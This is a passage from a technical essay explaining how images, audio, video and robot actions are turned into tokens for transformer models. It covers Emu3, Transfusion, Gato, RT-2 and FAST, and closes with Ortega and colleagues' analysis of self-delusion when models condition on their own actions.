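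Suppose the encoder outputs z = (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so the first entry is closer, the token is 1, and the decoder receives (1, 0). The second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. After training on many images, each entry ends up near the middle of the vectors that round to it. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the aim as having each entry summarise a cluster of encoder outputs.

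Rounding interferes with training. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a number changed slightly. If the encoder's 0.90 becomes 0.91, the nearest entry is still (1, 0), so the decoder's picture doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the encoder would learn nothing from the first term. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, works even though the gradient it gives the encoder isn't the true one. It computes the gradient at the decoder's input, (1, 0), and copies it unchanged to the encoder's output, (0.9, 0.2), as if no rounding had taken place.

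The copied gradient doesn't reflect how far z was from the entry or in which direction. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, restored that information by replacing the copying with a rotation and rescaling that maps z onto its entry. Reconstructions improved in all 11 training set-ups they tried, and the tokenisers used more of their codebooks. So poor training, rather than rounding itself, probably caused some of the loss in early tokenisers.

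The 2017 tokeniser turned a 128 by 128 image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 512 entries. Each token takes 9 bits, so the image shrank from 393,216 bits to 9,216, a factor of about 43. The decoded image was only slightly blurrier than the original. A second network, whose role a language model can take over, then learned to predict the tokens one after another and could generate new images.

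The same method gave a more worrying result on speech. The decoder produced the same words from tokens 64 times more compact than the waveform, but with altered intonation. van den Oord and colleagues present this as a success because the tokeniser had extracted the content of speech without being taught anything about language. That seems right if content means the words, but intonation is also part of the content for a listener trying to tell whether a speaker is being sarcastic.

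### Sound

Audio engineers avoid some of this loss by rounding several times. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) built *SoundStream*, a codec (a program that compresses and restores sound) for recordings with 24,000 samples a second. Its encoder shortens the recording in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8. Together these shorten it by a factor of 320, leaving 75 vectors, or frames, for each second.

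They wanted the codec to run at 6,000 bits a second, so each frame had 80 bits. A single codebook that used all 80 bits would need 2⁸⁰ entries, about a trillion trillion. Instead they used eight small codebooks in turn, a method called residual quantisation. The first codebook rounds the frame. The tokeniser subtracts the chosen entry from the frame, and the second codebook rounds what is left over. In the notation of *LACE* (2026), slightly simplified, layer l picks the entry qˡ nearest to the remainder rˡ and passes on

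rˡ⁺¹ = rˡ − qˡ, with r¹ equal to the original frame.

The decoder adds up all the chosen entries. For example, if a frame were just the number 0.73 and the first codebook held 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest entry would be 0.5, leaving an error of 0.23. If the second codebook held −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the entry nearest that error would be 0.2. The decoder would add 0.5 and 0.2 to get 0.7, which reduces the error to 0.03.

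Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries store only 8,192 vectors between them but can express 1,024⁸ = 2⁸⁰ combinations. An entry number from 1 to 1,024 takes 10 bits, and *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives the general formula for the bit rate R:

R = frames per second × codebooks × log₂(codebook size) = 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second

The same recording at 16 bits a sample takes 384,000 bits a second, or 64 times as much. SoundStream did better in listening tests at 3,000 bits a second than Opus, a standard internet codec, did at 12,000.

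The first codebook captures the coarse shape of the sound and later ones refine it, so an engineer can keep more detail by using more codebooks, but this gives a language model a longer sequence to process. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's EnCodec, which also has 75 frames a second and codebooks of 1,024 entries. It runs at rates from 1,500 bits a second with two codebooks to 24,000 with 32. At 6,000 bits a second, a transformer has to process 600 tokens for every second of speech.

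A designer can shorten this by predicting all of a frame's tokens at once. Défossez and colleagues did so with a small transformer, which needs 75 steps per second of audio however many codebooks it uses. It ignores any dependence between the tokens within a frame, which they say has a limited effect on the quality of its predictions. Using those predictions for arithmetic coding shrank the compressed files by up to a further 40%. Audio tokens evidently still have plenty of structure for next-token prediction to learn, as premise 2 requires.

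### Video, and how much of the picture survives

Successive frames of a video are very similar, so a good tokeniser compresses over time as well as within each frame. In *Emu3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built a tokeniser that reduces height and width by a factor of 8 each and time by a factor of 4. It turns four frames of 512 by 512 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 tokens, drawn from a codebook of 32,768 entries. A single image of that size also becomes 4,096 tokens.

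Even so, the token count grows quickly. At 24 frames a second, each second of video contains six groups of four frames, or 24,576 tokens, which adds up to 88 million tokens an hour. Emu3 can handle 131,072 tokens at a time, enough for 5.3 seconds of such video, and it generates five-second clips in one go. Doubling the height and width of the frames would quadruple the token count. Ordinary attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a clip twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

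An uncompressed 512 by 512 image takes 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 = 6,291,456 bits. The 4,096 tokens take 15 bits each, or 61,440 bits in total, about 1% of the original. When the same number of tokens encodes four frames of video, the share is about a quarter of 1%. BAAI's next model, described in *Emu3.5* (2025), compresses still images further, using 1,024 tokens for a 512 by 512 image and a codebook of 131,072 entries.

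| Tokeniser | Input | Tokens | Bits per token | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Oord and colleagues | 128 × 128 image | 1,024 | 9 | 43 times |
| SoundStream, eight codebooks | One second of sound | 600 | 10 | 64 times |
| Emu3 | 512 × 512 image | 4,096 | 15 | 102 times |
| Emu3 | Four 512 × 512 frames | 4,096 | 15 | 410 times |
| Emu3.5 | 512 × 512 image | 1,024 | 17 | 361 times |

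These ratios make the loss look worse than it is, because many of the raw bits are redundant, as in LeCun's byte counts. It is more informative to compare the decoded pictures with the originals. Wang and colleagues did this on 3,172 videos and got a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.69 decibels at 512 by 512. The definition is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared error of a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. A PSNR of 22.69 means an MSE of about 350, so a typical value is off by about 19. That is a large error for anyone who needs the exact pixels. But on LPIPS, which uses a vision network to estimate how different two pictures look to people, the score was 0.112, where 0 means no difference. The decoded video apparently looks much like the original although its fine texture is often wrong. A still image doesn't have to share its 4,096 tokens with three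 other frames and presumably comes out better.

### Emu3 and Emu3.5

Emu3 is probably the purest test of the tokenisation reply so far. The paper's full title is "Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", and the model's design follows that claim. BAAI built an 8-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Llama 2, an ordinary text model. The main change was to enlarge the vocabulary to 184,622 entries to make room for the 32,768 visual tokens. BAAI trained the model from scratch on text and images, then added video in a second stage.

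Each training document has a caption, a line of plain text giving the resolution (and, for video, the frame rate and duration), and then the visual tokens, with special markers at the ends of rows and frames. In some documents the caption comes after the visual tokens, so the model learns to describe images and video as well as generate them. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but visual tokens are weighted half as much as text tokens because they would otherwise dominate by sheer number.

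Emu3's results were good for 2024. On GenEval, which checks whether a generated picture contains the objects, colours and positions in the request, it scored 0.66, with a second model expanding the short requests. Among other image generators, SDXL scored 0.55, DALL-E 3 0.67 and Stable Diffusion 3 0.74. People who compared pictures for 100 requests rated Emu3 above SDXL and level with DALL-E 3. On VBench, a test of generated video, Emu3 scored 80.96, while the best of 13 systems using the rival method, diffusion, scored 82.32. Emu3 also had a higher average score than LLaVA-1.6, a text model with a vision encoder attached, on twelve tests of questions about images. It was much better at reading text in pictures and somewhat worse on MMMU, a set of university-level problems.

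Wang and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction has advantages in the search for general multimodal intelligence, "bringing us closer to the realization of artificial general intelligence." Their results support premise 2, since an architecture designed for text, trained with the loss used for text, learned to generate pictures and short videos and to answer questions about pictures. The results give much weaker support for the step to AGI, because the tests cover a narrow range of tasks and Emu3 handles neither sound nor action. BAAI also tuned the trained network separately for generating pictures and for answering questions, so Emu3 isn't one finished model. The picture captions came from a captioning model that BAAI had tuned on about a million examples made with OpenAI's GPT-4V, so Emu3 didn't learn to connect words and images from raw data alone.

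*Emu3.5* reports a much bigger attempt, with 34.1 billion parameters and about 13 trillion training tokens. More than half of the tokens came from 63 million internet videos, totaling 790 years of footage. BAAI also added reinforcement learning. The resulting model generated and edited pictures about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a leading commercial system at the time. On the English version of OneIG-Bench, for instance, it scored 0.564 to Google's 0.550. It could also produce illustrated stories and step-by-step instructions. During training, its loss fell steadily on nine held-out datasets, some of them unlike anything it had trained on.

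BAAI's model card, *Emu3.5*, describes a system without "modality adapters or task-specific heads". In other respects, Emu3.5 is a less pure example of this approach than Emu3. BAAI started from Qwen3, a finished text model, so not all of Emu3.5's knowledge of the world comes from multimodal training. BAAI also retrained it to predict an image's tokens in parallel, which is about 20 times faster than predicting them one at a time. A separate diffusion model turns its still frames into video.

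The video data also contain less visual information than 790 years suggests, because BAAI kept an average of 0.27 frames a second from the long videos, or one every 3.7 seconds. A glass knocked off a table lands in less than half a second, so it will usually be whole in one frame and broken in the next. A model can learn from this that falling glasses break, but hardly anything about how they fall. The soundtrack goes into the training data only as a transcript of the speech, so the sound of the glass breaking is left out. Emu3.5 is good evidence that token prediction scales to pictures and to the order of events, but it provides little evidence on whether the method can learn motion, since the diffusion decoder supplies most of that.

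### Keeping images continuous

The alternative is to leave images as real numbers and change the loss. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained one transformer, mostly at Meta, to predict the next token for text and to run diffusion for images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε to get

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

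where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so later steps are noisier. The network receives x_t, the step t and any accompanying text c, and estimates the noise. Its error is

L_diffusion = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the estimate. No codebook or list of probabilities is involved, only the distance between two lists of numbers. The loss for the whole model is a weighted sum:

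L = L_text + λ L_diffusion, with λ = 5

L_text is the cross-entropy from ordinary language modelling. In attention, a text token can draw only on what came before it, while an image patch can draw on every other patch of the same image. To produce a picture, the model writes a start-of-image marker. The program then appends patches of pure noise, and the network removes the noise from all of them together over 250 steps before it goes back to writing text.

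Zhou and colleagues compared this with the recipe of Chameleon, an earlier Meta model that used discrete tokens throughout. They trained both designs at several sizes on the same data, with image compressors that differed only in the rounding step and its loss. They measured image quality by FID, which is how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. At 7 billion parameters, Transfusion had an FID of 16.8 and the Chameleon recipe 29.6. Transfusion matched the Chameleon recipe's image quality with a thirty-fourth of the computation. It matched its captioning with about a fifth, and its results on tests of pure text, which both designs model in the same way, with 50 to 60%.

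The result for text is the strangest, and image tokens seem to be partly responsible. In a smaller experiment, adding diffusion to a Llama 2 text model raised its perplexity on web text from 10.1 to 10.4. Chameleon's changes to keep training stable raised it to 11.0, and adding image tokens raised it to 11.8. One guess from Zhou and colleagues is that words and image tokens compete for probability because they share an output list.

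The factor of 34 does not isolate the effect of rounding, because Transfusion also lets the patches of an image draw on one another, whereas Chameleon produces them in a fixed order. When Zhou and colleagues imposed the fixed order on a small version of Transfusion, its FID worsened from 20.3 to 61.3. Much of Transfusion's advantage may therefore come from dropping the left-to-right order, which suits sentences better than pictures. Some discrete models have since caught up on some measures. Emu3 scored 0.66 on GenEval (with its requests expanded) to Transfusion's 0.63, though its FID was worse, at 12.8 to 6.8. Both comparisons reflect differences in data and size as well as method.

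Meta's researchers have mostly stayed with continuous images. Tong and colleagues use flow matching, a newer relative of diffusion. It blends noise and image along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z₀, where ε is the noise and z₀ is the clean image, and trains the network to output the direction from noise to image, z₀ − ε. Their loss weights text by 1 and images by 3. For video, they treat each frame as a block whose patches can draw on one another and on all earlier frames, but not later ones. The model thus predicts the next frame as a whole, much as a language model predicts the next word.

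### What rounding to a codebook loses

Zhou and colleagues describe their method, Transfusion, as having no information loss, which can only mean no loss from rounding. Their compressor loses some detail before the transformer receives an image, because it reduces 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 colour values to 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 real numbers. The Chameleon recipe also rounds, which removes more detail. It has one token from a codebook of 16,384 entries, or 14 bits, for each group of eight real numbers in Transfusion.

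The best comparison is *AToken*, in which Lu, Song and colleagues at Apple trained a single tokeniser for images, video and three-dimensional objects, in a continuous and a discrete version. The tokeniser places all three in a space with four coordinates, three for position and one for time. An image is a flat slice of this space, a video is a stack of slices, and an object is a set of points on a surface. The discrete version rounds each of 48 numbers to one of four levels instead of learning a codebook. It then packs the rounded numbers six at a time into eight tokens, each with 4⁶ = 4,096 possible values.

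| Measure | Continuous | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Images: PSNR (higher is better) | 29.72 | 27.00 |
| Images: distance from real image statistics (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Images: recognition accuracy | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Video: PSNR (higher is better) | 36.07 | 33.12 |
| Video: distance from real video statistics (lower is better) | 3.01 | 22.16 |
| 3D objects: PSNR (higher is better) | 28.28 | 28.17 |

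A drop of about 3 decibels means the squared error nearly doubles. Video degrades most, with a distance from real video seven times as great, while 3D objects barely degrade. AToken computes recognition from the numbers before the rounding step, so the identical recognition scores don't show that rounding removes texture and leaves meaning intact. Emu3 is better evidence that discrete tokens keep enough information for understanding, because it can answer questions about pictures from those tokens alone.

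Information is lost because a short list of possible tokens is combined with a short sequence, not because the tokens are discrete. Any digital photograph is discrete too. A designer can relax either limit, as EnCodec does with extra codebooks and AToken does with eight tokens for each position. The more serious problem may be that the tokeniser's training determines what to discard before anyone knows the task. Training rewards pictures that look right overall, so the tokeniser is penalised little for losing a crack in a weld or the last digit on a meter, which covers few pixels. A transformer can't recover that detail later, however large it is. BAAI offers an optional diffusion decoder for Emu3.5 that sharpens lettering and faces. Since it works from the same tokens as the plain decoder, at least some of the sharper detail must be a plausible guess, which is fine for illustration but dangerous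 for reading a meter. Continuous tokens reduce this problem but don't remove it, because their encoders compress too.

AToken is also a step towards the general tokeniser that the reply seems to need. Older designs either preserved detail for drawing or extracted meaning for recognition. A few, such as UniTok in 2025, did both, but only for still images. In AToken, training on one kind of data helped with others. Adding 3D objects raised the PSNR for video from 35.63 to 36.07. But a smaller version, with 192 million parameters, got worse at images as Apple added other kinds of data, while the main version, with about 800 million, got better. AToken doesn't cover sound, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on separate tasks. They leave building a single model that uses all of its abilities to future work, citing a lack of computing power.

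### Whether such a model is still an LLM

A text model with a vision encoder attached is an LLM by the definition used so far, since it still learns mainly to predict text. Emu3 is a borderline case because it has an LLM's architecture and loss, but much of what it predicts is images. Transfusion is further from an LLM, because for half of its training data it neither predicts a next token nor assigns probabilities to a list of possible tokens. It also falls outside Karpathy's formulation, which was about streams of discrete tokens. Its success therefore doesn't straightforwardly support the claim that LLMs will reach AGI because everything can become discrete tokens. If anything, its comparison with Chameleon suggests that turning images into discrete tokens was an inefficient way to handle them in 2024.

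The wider version, that a transformer can learn from any kind of data put into a sequence, holds up rather well. It works with discrete tokens, continuous ones, and mixtures such as Emu3.5 with its diffusion decoder. If a model like Transfusion became AGI, only the prediction claim would be in question, and the answer would depend on whether removing noise from a frame counts as predicting tokens. It would be odd to say that it doesn't, at least for Tong and colleagues' version, which predicts each frame from the ones before. Sutton's objections and LeCun's objection to predicting raw detail apply to that model as much as to Emu3. The model clearly avoids only the objection that nobody can list the possible next frames of a video and give each a probability, because it doesn't need the list.

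## Turning motion, robot control and interaction into tokens

Premise 1 of the tokenisation reply covers what a person does as well as what they see and hear. Each command to a robot arm needs only about seven numbers, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of colour values in a small photograph. But the arm may need 50 commands a second, and its movements change what its cameras show next. Engineers have fairly good ways to handle the speed, but better tokens don't help with the harder problem of a system influencing its own future data.

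### Gato

DeepMind's Gato, the system that prompted de Freitas's "Game is Over" remark, put text, pictures, game controls and robot movements into the sequence of a single transformer. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, gave text the token numbers 0 to 31,999 and placed continuous readings, such as the speed of a joint, just above that range. Sensor readings can be of any size, so the tokeniser first squashes each reading x with the formula

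F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(256 × 100 + 1)

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. It clips anything still outside the interval from −1 to 1, cuts the interval into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 0, and adds 32,000 to the bin number.

Suppose a joint is turning at 2.5 radians a second. With natural logarithms, F(2.5) = log 251 / log 25,601 = 5.525 / 10.150 = 0.5444. The position among the bins is (0.5444 + 1) / 2 × 1,024 = 790.7, so the reading falls in bin 790 and the token is 32,790. The logarithm makes each bin cover a range of about 0.0002 for readings near zero and 0.05 for readings near 2.5, so Gato records slow movements more finely than fast ones. Gato does not apply F to its own commands, because they already lie between −1 and 1.

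Images enter as patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each represented as a continuous token. Each moment of a game or robot task becomes observation tokens, followed by a separator and then action tokens.

Gato had 1.2 billion parameters, few enough to control a robot in real time, and trained on 604 tasks, most of them games and simulated robots. It learned the control tasks mostly by imitating specialist systems, many of them trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score, it got above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It averaged 93 on BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles on a grid, and 87 on a collection of simulated arm tasks, but only 31 on 51 Atari games. It reached the average human score on 23 of those games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44, so training on many kinds of task seems to have lowered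 Gato's Atari performance. On a real arm, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a system built for that one job.

Skills transferred poorly between different kinds of task. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks, trained smaller versions of Gato on various mixtures of the remaining data, and tuned each version on the held-back tasks. Earlier training on text and images made no difference to swinging up a pole, made a simulated assembly task harder to learn, and helped in a three-dimensional game with natural-looking scenes. For Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did best. Skills transferred much better between closely related tasks. After learning to stack red blocks on blue ones, Gato needed 500 real demonstrations and some simulated ones to stack blue on green 60% of the time, while a network trained only on the real demonstrations succeeded 0.5%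 of the time. The Next Web's comparison of Gato to a console full of games was harsh but mostly fair.

Gato's loss counts only text and actions, not images or sensor readings, so it never learns to predict how the world responds. An interleaved log of this kind therefore doesn't answer Sutton's complaint that LLMs predict what to say and not what will happen. The real robot needed 20 commands a second, and predicting tokens one at a time was too slow, so Reed and colleagues cut the history to a single moment and had the network produce all the tokens of a command at once.

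### Robot commands written as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models already trained on web text and images and taught them to write robot commands as text. A command specifies how far to move the gripper along three axes, how far to rotate it about three, how wide to open it and whether to stop. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 bins and writes the bin numbers, so a command might be "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One of the two base models already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, the researchers overwrote the 256 least-used text tokens to represent the bins.

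RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. On familiar tasks RT-2 did no better than its predecessor, even though it had 5 to 55 billion parameters and its predecessor had only 35 million. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor. It could also obey "move apple to 3", although the robot data included no such cues. Training the 5-billion-parameter network from scratch gave very poor results, so this ability came from the web data. RT-2 showed much stronger transfer than Gato, probably because it started from a far more capable model.

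Knowledge of words and pictures transferred to the robot. Brohan and colleagues report that it learned no new movements from the web data, only new situations in which to use the movements it already had. The shared vocabulary let a model that could identify a strawberry direct an arm that could already pick things up, but training on text about knitting would not have enabled the arm to knit.

### The cost of binning and what FAST saves

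The largest version of RT-2 issued one to three commands a second. Folding a shirt may take 50 a second, and binning then produces many tokens. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the number of tokens as L = TD, where T is the number of time steps and D the number of quantities to control. An arm with 7 joints that receives 50 commands a second needs 50 × 7 = 350 tokens a second, and a pair of arms needs 700. Gato's window of 1,024 tokens would hold less than three seconds of one arm's movement, even without images.

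Those tokens are also bad to learn from when readings are frequent. Take a joint that moves through a tenth of its range in a second, or about 26 of 256 bins. At 5 readings a second, it moves about five bins between readings. At 50 readings a second, it moves about half a bin, so about half of the joint's tokens repeat the one before. A model can then get a low loss by copying the previous token, and learn very little about the movement. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small transformer that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. Only the number of readings per curve changed, from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply, until the model just repeated its first value.

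FAST compresses the movement first, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use. The transform describes a curve as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. For N readings x₀, …, x_N₋₁ of one joint, the strength of wave k is

cₖ = sₖ Σₙ xₙ cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2N)

with the usual scaling s₀ = √(1/N) and sₖ = √(2/N) for the rest. FAST multiplies each strength by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. For the readings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the strengths are 0.80, −0.45, 0 and −0.03, which become 8, −4, 0 and 0. Decoding these gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.51 and 0.66, a fair copy from two numbers that aren't zero. Longer smooth movements leave long runs of zeros. FAST lists the slow waves of every joint before the fast ones, then merges frequent combinations into single tokens, as text tokenisers do with letters.

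| Robot data | Quantities | Readings a second | Binning: tokens a second | FAST: tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, one arm | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, one arm | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table, one arm | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs at most about 30 tokens a second for each arm, however often the robot takes readings, so the 350 tokens in the example fall by more than 90%. Robot models that used binning made no progress on clearing a table or folding shirts, but the same models learned both tasks with FAST. The result supports premise 2, with the qualification that a transformer could learn these movements by next-token prediction only after somebody had found suitable tokens.

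Pertsch and colleagues trained their general model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which compresses to between 1 and 2 billion action tokens. The training text for Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 contains roughly ten thousand times as many tokens.

### People, vehicles and unlabelled video

Motion capture and traffic records have also been turned into tokens. MotionGPT, a 2023 model, matches short stretches of human movement to a codebook of 512 entries and adds those entries to a text model's vocabulary, so that the model can turn a description into a movement or the reverse. MotionLM, published the same year by researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, represents the paths of interacting road users as tokens. Each token records how a road user's velocity changes over half a second, with 13 possible changes along each of two axes, giving a vocabulary of 169. The model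 forecasts traffic much as a language model writes a sentence, except that at every step it adds a token for each of several road users, and each one's next token depends on what the others have just done.

Video is far more plentiful than recordings of actions, but it doesn't come with a record of the actions it shows. In 2022, OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft and logged their key presses and mouse movements. It trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this data to infer the actions from the video, then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of video from the web.

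Latent-action models can learn from video without action labels. In DeepMind's Genie (2024), an encoder assigned one of eight codes to the change between successive frames of a video game, and a decoder predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too few to describe a picture, so training pushed the encoder to use the code for whatever best explained the change, such as a jump. *ALAM* (2026) applies a latent-action model to robots.

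However, a code of this kind represents what changed, regardless of the cause. In a platform game the cause is usually the player, but in a video of a street it may be a passing bus or an unsteady camera. Connecting the codes to a robot's motors still requires labelled data, and a video of a hand holding an egg doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing.

### Discrete or continuous actions in 2026

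Most leading robot models of 2026 produce continuous movements, though several of them learn partly from discrete tokens. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) attributes the shift to continuous output to its precision and to the ability of diffusion models to represent several good actions at once. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a network trained to output one best number may average the two and drive into the obstacle. But discrete tokens also avoid this averaging, because the model can give half of the probability to each side.

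Speed is probably the stronger reason. Pertsch and colleagues compared FAST with diffusion in π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The diffusion version produced a second of movement in about 100 milliseconds by running a small "action expert" of 300 million parameters ten times. The FAST version took about 750 milliseconds because it ran a network of 2 billion parameters once for each of 30 to 60 tokens. It matched the diffusion version's performance with a fifth of the training computation, but according to *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) it took twice as long to clear a table. The diffusion version, however, often ignored its instructions.

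Physical Intelligence used both approaches in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The model's 4-billion-parameter backbone, which began as a vision-language model, learns to predict FAST tokens with ordinary cross-entropy. An 860-million-parameter expert takes the backbone's internal numbers as input and generates the movement by flow matching, the noise-removing method that Tong and colleagues used for images. During training, a stop-gradient prevents the expert's errors from altering the backbone, which protects its existing knowledge of language.

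*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes Nvidia's GR00T as having a slow network that interprets the scene and a fast one that generates movement by flow matching. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests two "world action models", which learn to predict video together with actions. Both generate actions as continuous values. Google DeepMind (2026) lists the output of its Gemini Robotics On-Device model as "robot actions as numerical values", which could mean either tokens or continuous values.

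The debate over discrete actions is still open. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) cites evidence that tuning with discrete tokens preserves more of a model's earlier knowledge. *M2Tok* (2026) keeps a fully discrete design to reuse the training recipes and speed improvements developed for LLMs. *ActionPiece* (2026) tries to make similar tokens stand for similar movements, which cross-entropy doesn't encourage because it penalises a slightly wrong movement as heavily as a very wrong one. Many older comparisons were also unfair. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* points out that their discrete systems often predicted one action at a time or had a simpler output layer, so some of the failures may have had little to do with discreteness.

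*X-Tokenizer* (2026) adds that discrete tokens help a hybrid only if they are meaningful to the model rather than arbitrary numbers. Karpathy's version of the reply, which treats choices of action as one more stream of discrete tokens, is therefore a better account of how robot models learn than of how they move. Touch is a bigger gap. The inputs to π0.7 are instructions, camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and don't include pressure on the fingers.

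### Interaction as a sequence

An interaction can be recorded as a single sequence in which an observation is followed by an action, perhaps a reward, and then the next observation. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, precedes each action with the total reward still to come, so that a user can later ask for a high score and have the model generate the actions. Gato leaves rewards out of its sequence, but its developers used them beforehand to discard episodes that scored below 80% of the specialist's level.

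Chatbots interact through tool calls. The model writes a request in an agreed format, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the sequence as more tokens. Robots can work this way too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a planning model that can call Google Search or any user-defined function and leaves the movements to a separate action model.

Live speech is harder because people don't always wait for each other to finish. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handles this with two parallel streams of audio tokens, one for the user and one for itself. Each stream has eight tokens for every 80 milliseconds, or 100 a second, even during silence. The model can therefore learn from recordings when to pause and when to interrupt, which it couldn't learn from an ordinary chat transcript because transcripts don't record timing.

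### Conditioning on an action and performing it

All these formats record interaction well enough. But Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shaking the foundations*, seven months before Gato appeared, that using such a record to choose actions is a separate problem. Reed and de Freitas, who both worked on Gato, were co-authors.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. The model predicts perfectly well. It gives each box a probability of one half of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize.

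Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random and, since every choice in its records led to a prize, predicts a prize with certainty. The real chance is one half. The model has treated its own guess as though an informed expert had made it. In symbols, with θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box opened, the model computes

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

when it should compute

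P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

The first formula conditions on the action and so counts it as evidence about θ. In the second, do(a) means performing the action. A choice made without knowing θ is not evidence about θ, so the probability of θ stays at one half. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the error of treating such a choice as evidence.

The problem can get worse with repetition. The second example is a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats the pull as the expert's, it has two pieces of evidence. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and a loss is a third as likely on the best arm. Combined,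 these double the odds that arm 3 is best from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the pull as its own act, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability drops from 20% to 8%.

A model that conditions on its own actions can become more confident in a losing arm each time it loses. In one run of 20 pulls, it chose arm 3 nineteen times, won five times and never tried the best arm. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When Ortega and colleagues used the do(a) formula instead, it moved towards the best arm in all three runs.

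Language models face the same problem, because every word they write becomes part of the text they condition on. The paper opens with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction, and then repeats the mistake. A chatbot that gets a date wrong early in an answer may continue as if someone who knew the date had written it. Chat formats mark which side produced each stretch of text, but this can't help much if knowledgeable people wrote all the model's turns in the training data. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of x and do(x) as different symbols that the model has to learn separately.

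The error disappears if the model can observe everything relevant that the expert knew. A clear camera view and an explicit instruction may be enough for picking up a cup, but not for opening a drawer that might be locked. To reduce the problem, Gato's developers put a demonstration of the task at the start of the sequence, so that the model had less to guess. But some of their data still carried the risk, because the program that supplied the BabyAI examples used information hidden from Gato. Gato still scored above 80 on nearly every BabyAI level. Two of the three exceptions involve unlocking doors, where hidden information would presumably be most useful, though nobody has shown that self-delusion was the cause.

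### Training on the model's own attempts

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training. At each step it chooses an action, which goes into the history along with its real consequences. An expert who knows the hidden facts then says what they would have done, and that answer is the target for the usual cross-entropy loss. Because the histories contain the model's own uninformed choices, it learns not to treat those choices as evidence about the hidden facts.

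Reinforcement learning should have a similar effect without the expert. A model that opened boxes for itself would find a frog half the time, and its predicted chance of a prize would fall to one half. Chatbots trained heavily this way should be less prone to self-delusion than the models of 2021, at least in the kinds of interaction they practised.

Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the expert pulled arm 2 and the model would have pulled arm 4, the recording doesn't show what arm 4 would have paid. Switching to another recording that starts with arm 4 doesn't help, because that expert probably had a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues stress that neither more data nor a more capable network removes the bias. They considered learning such behaviour from demonstrations alone an open problem that required assumptions about what the expert knew. This limits premise 3 of the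 tokenisation reply, since more recordings and more parameters make the model better at predicting experts without correcting this error. The same network can learn from its own attempts, so the limit doesn't come from transformers or tokens.

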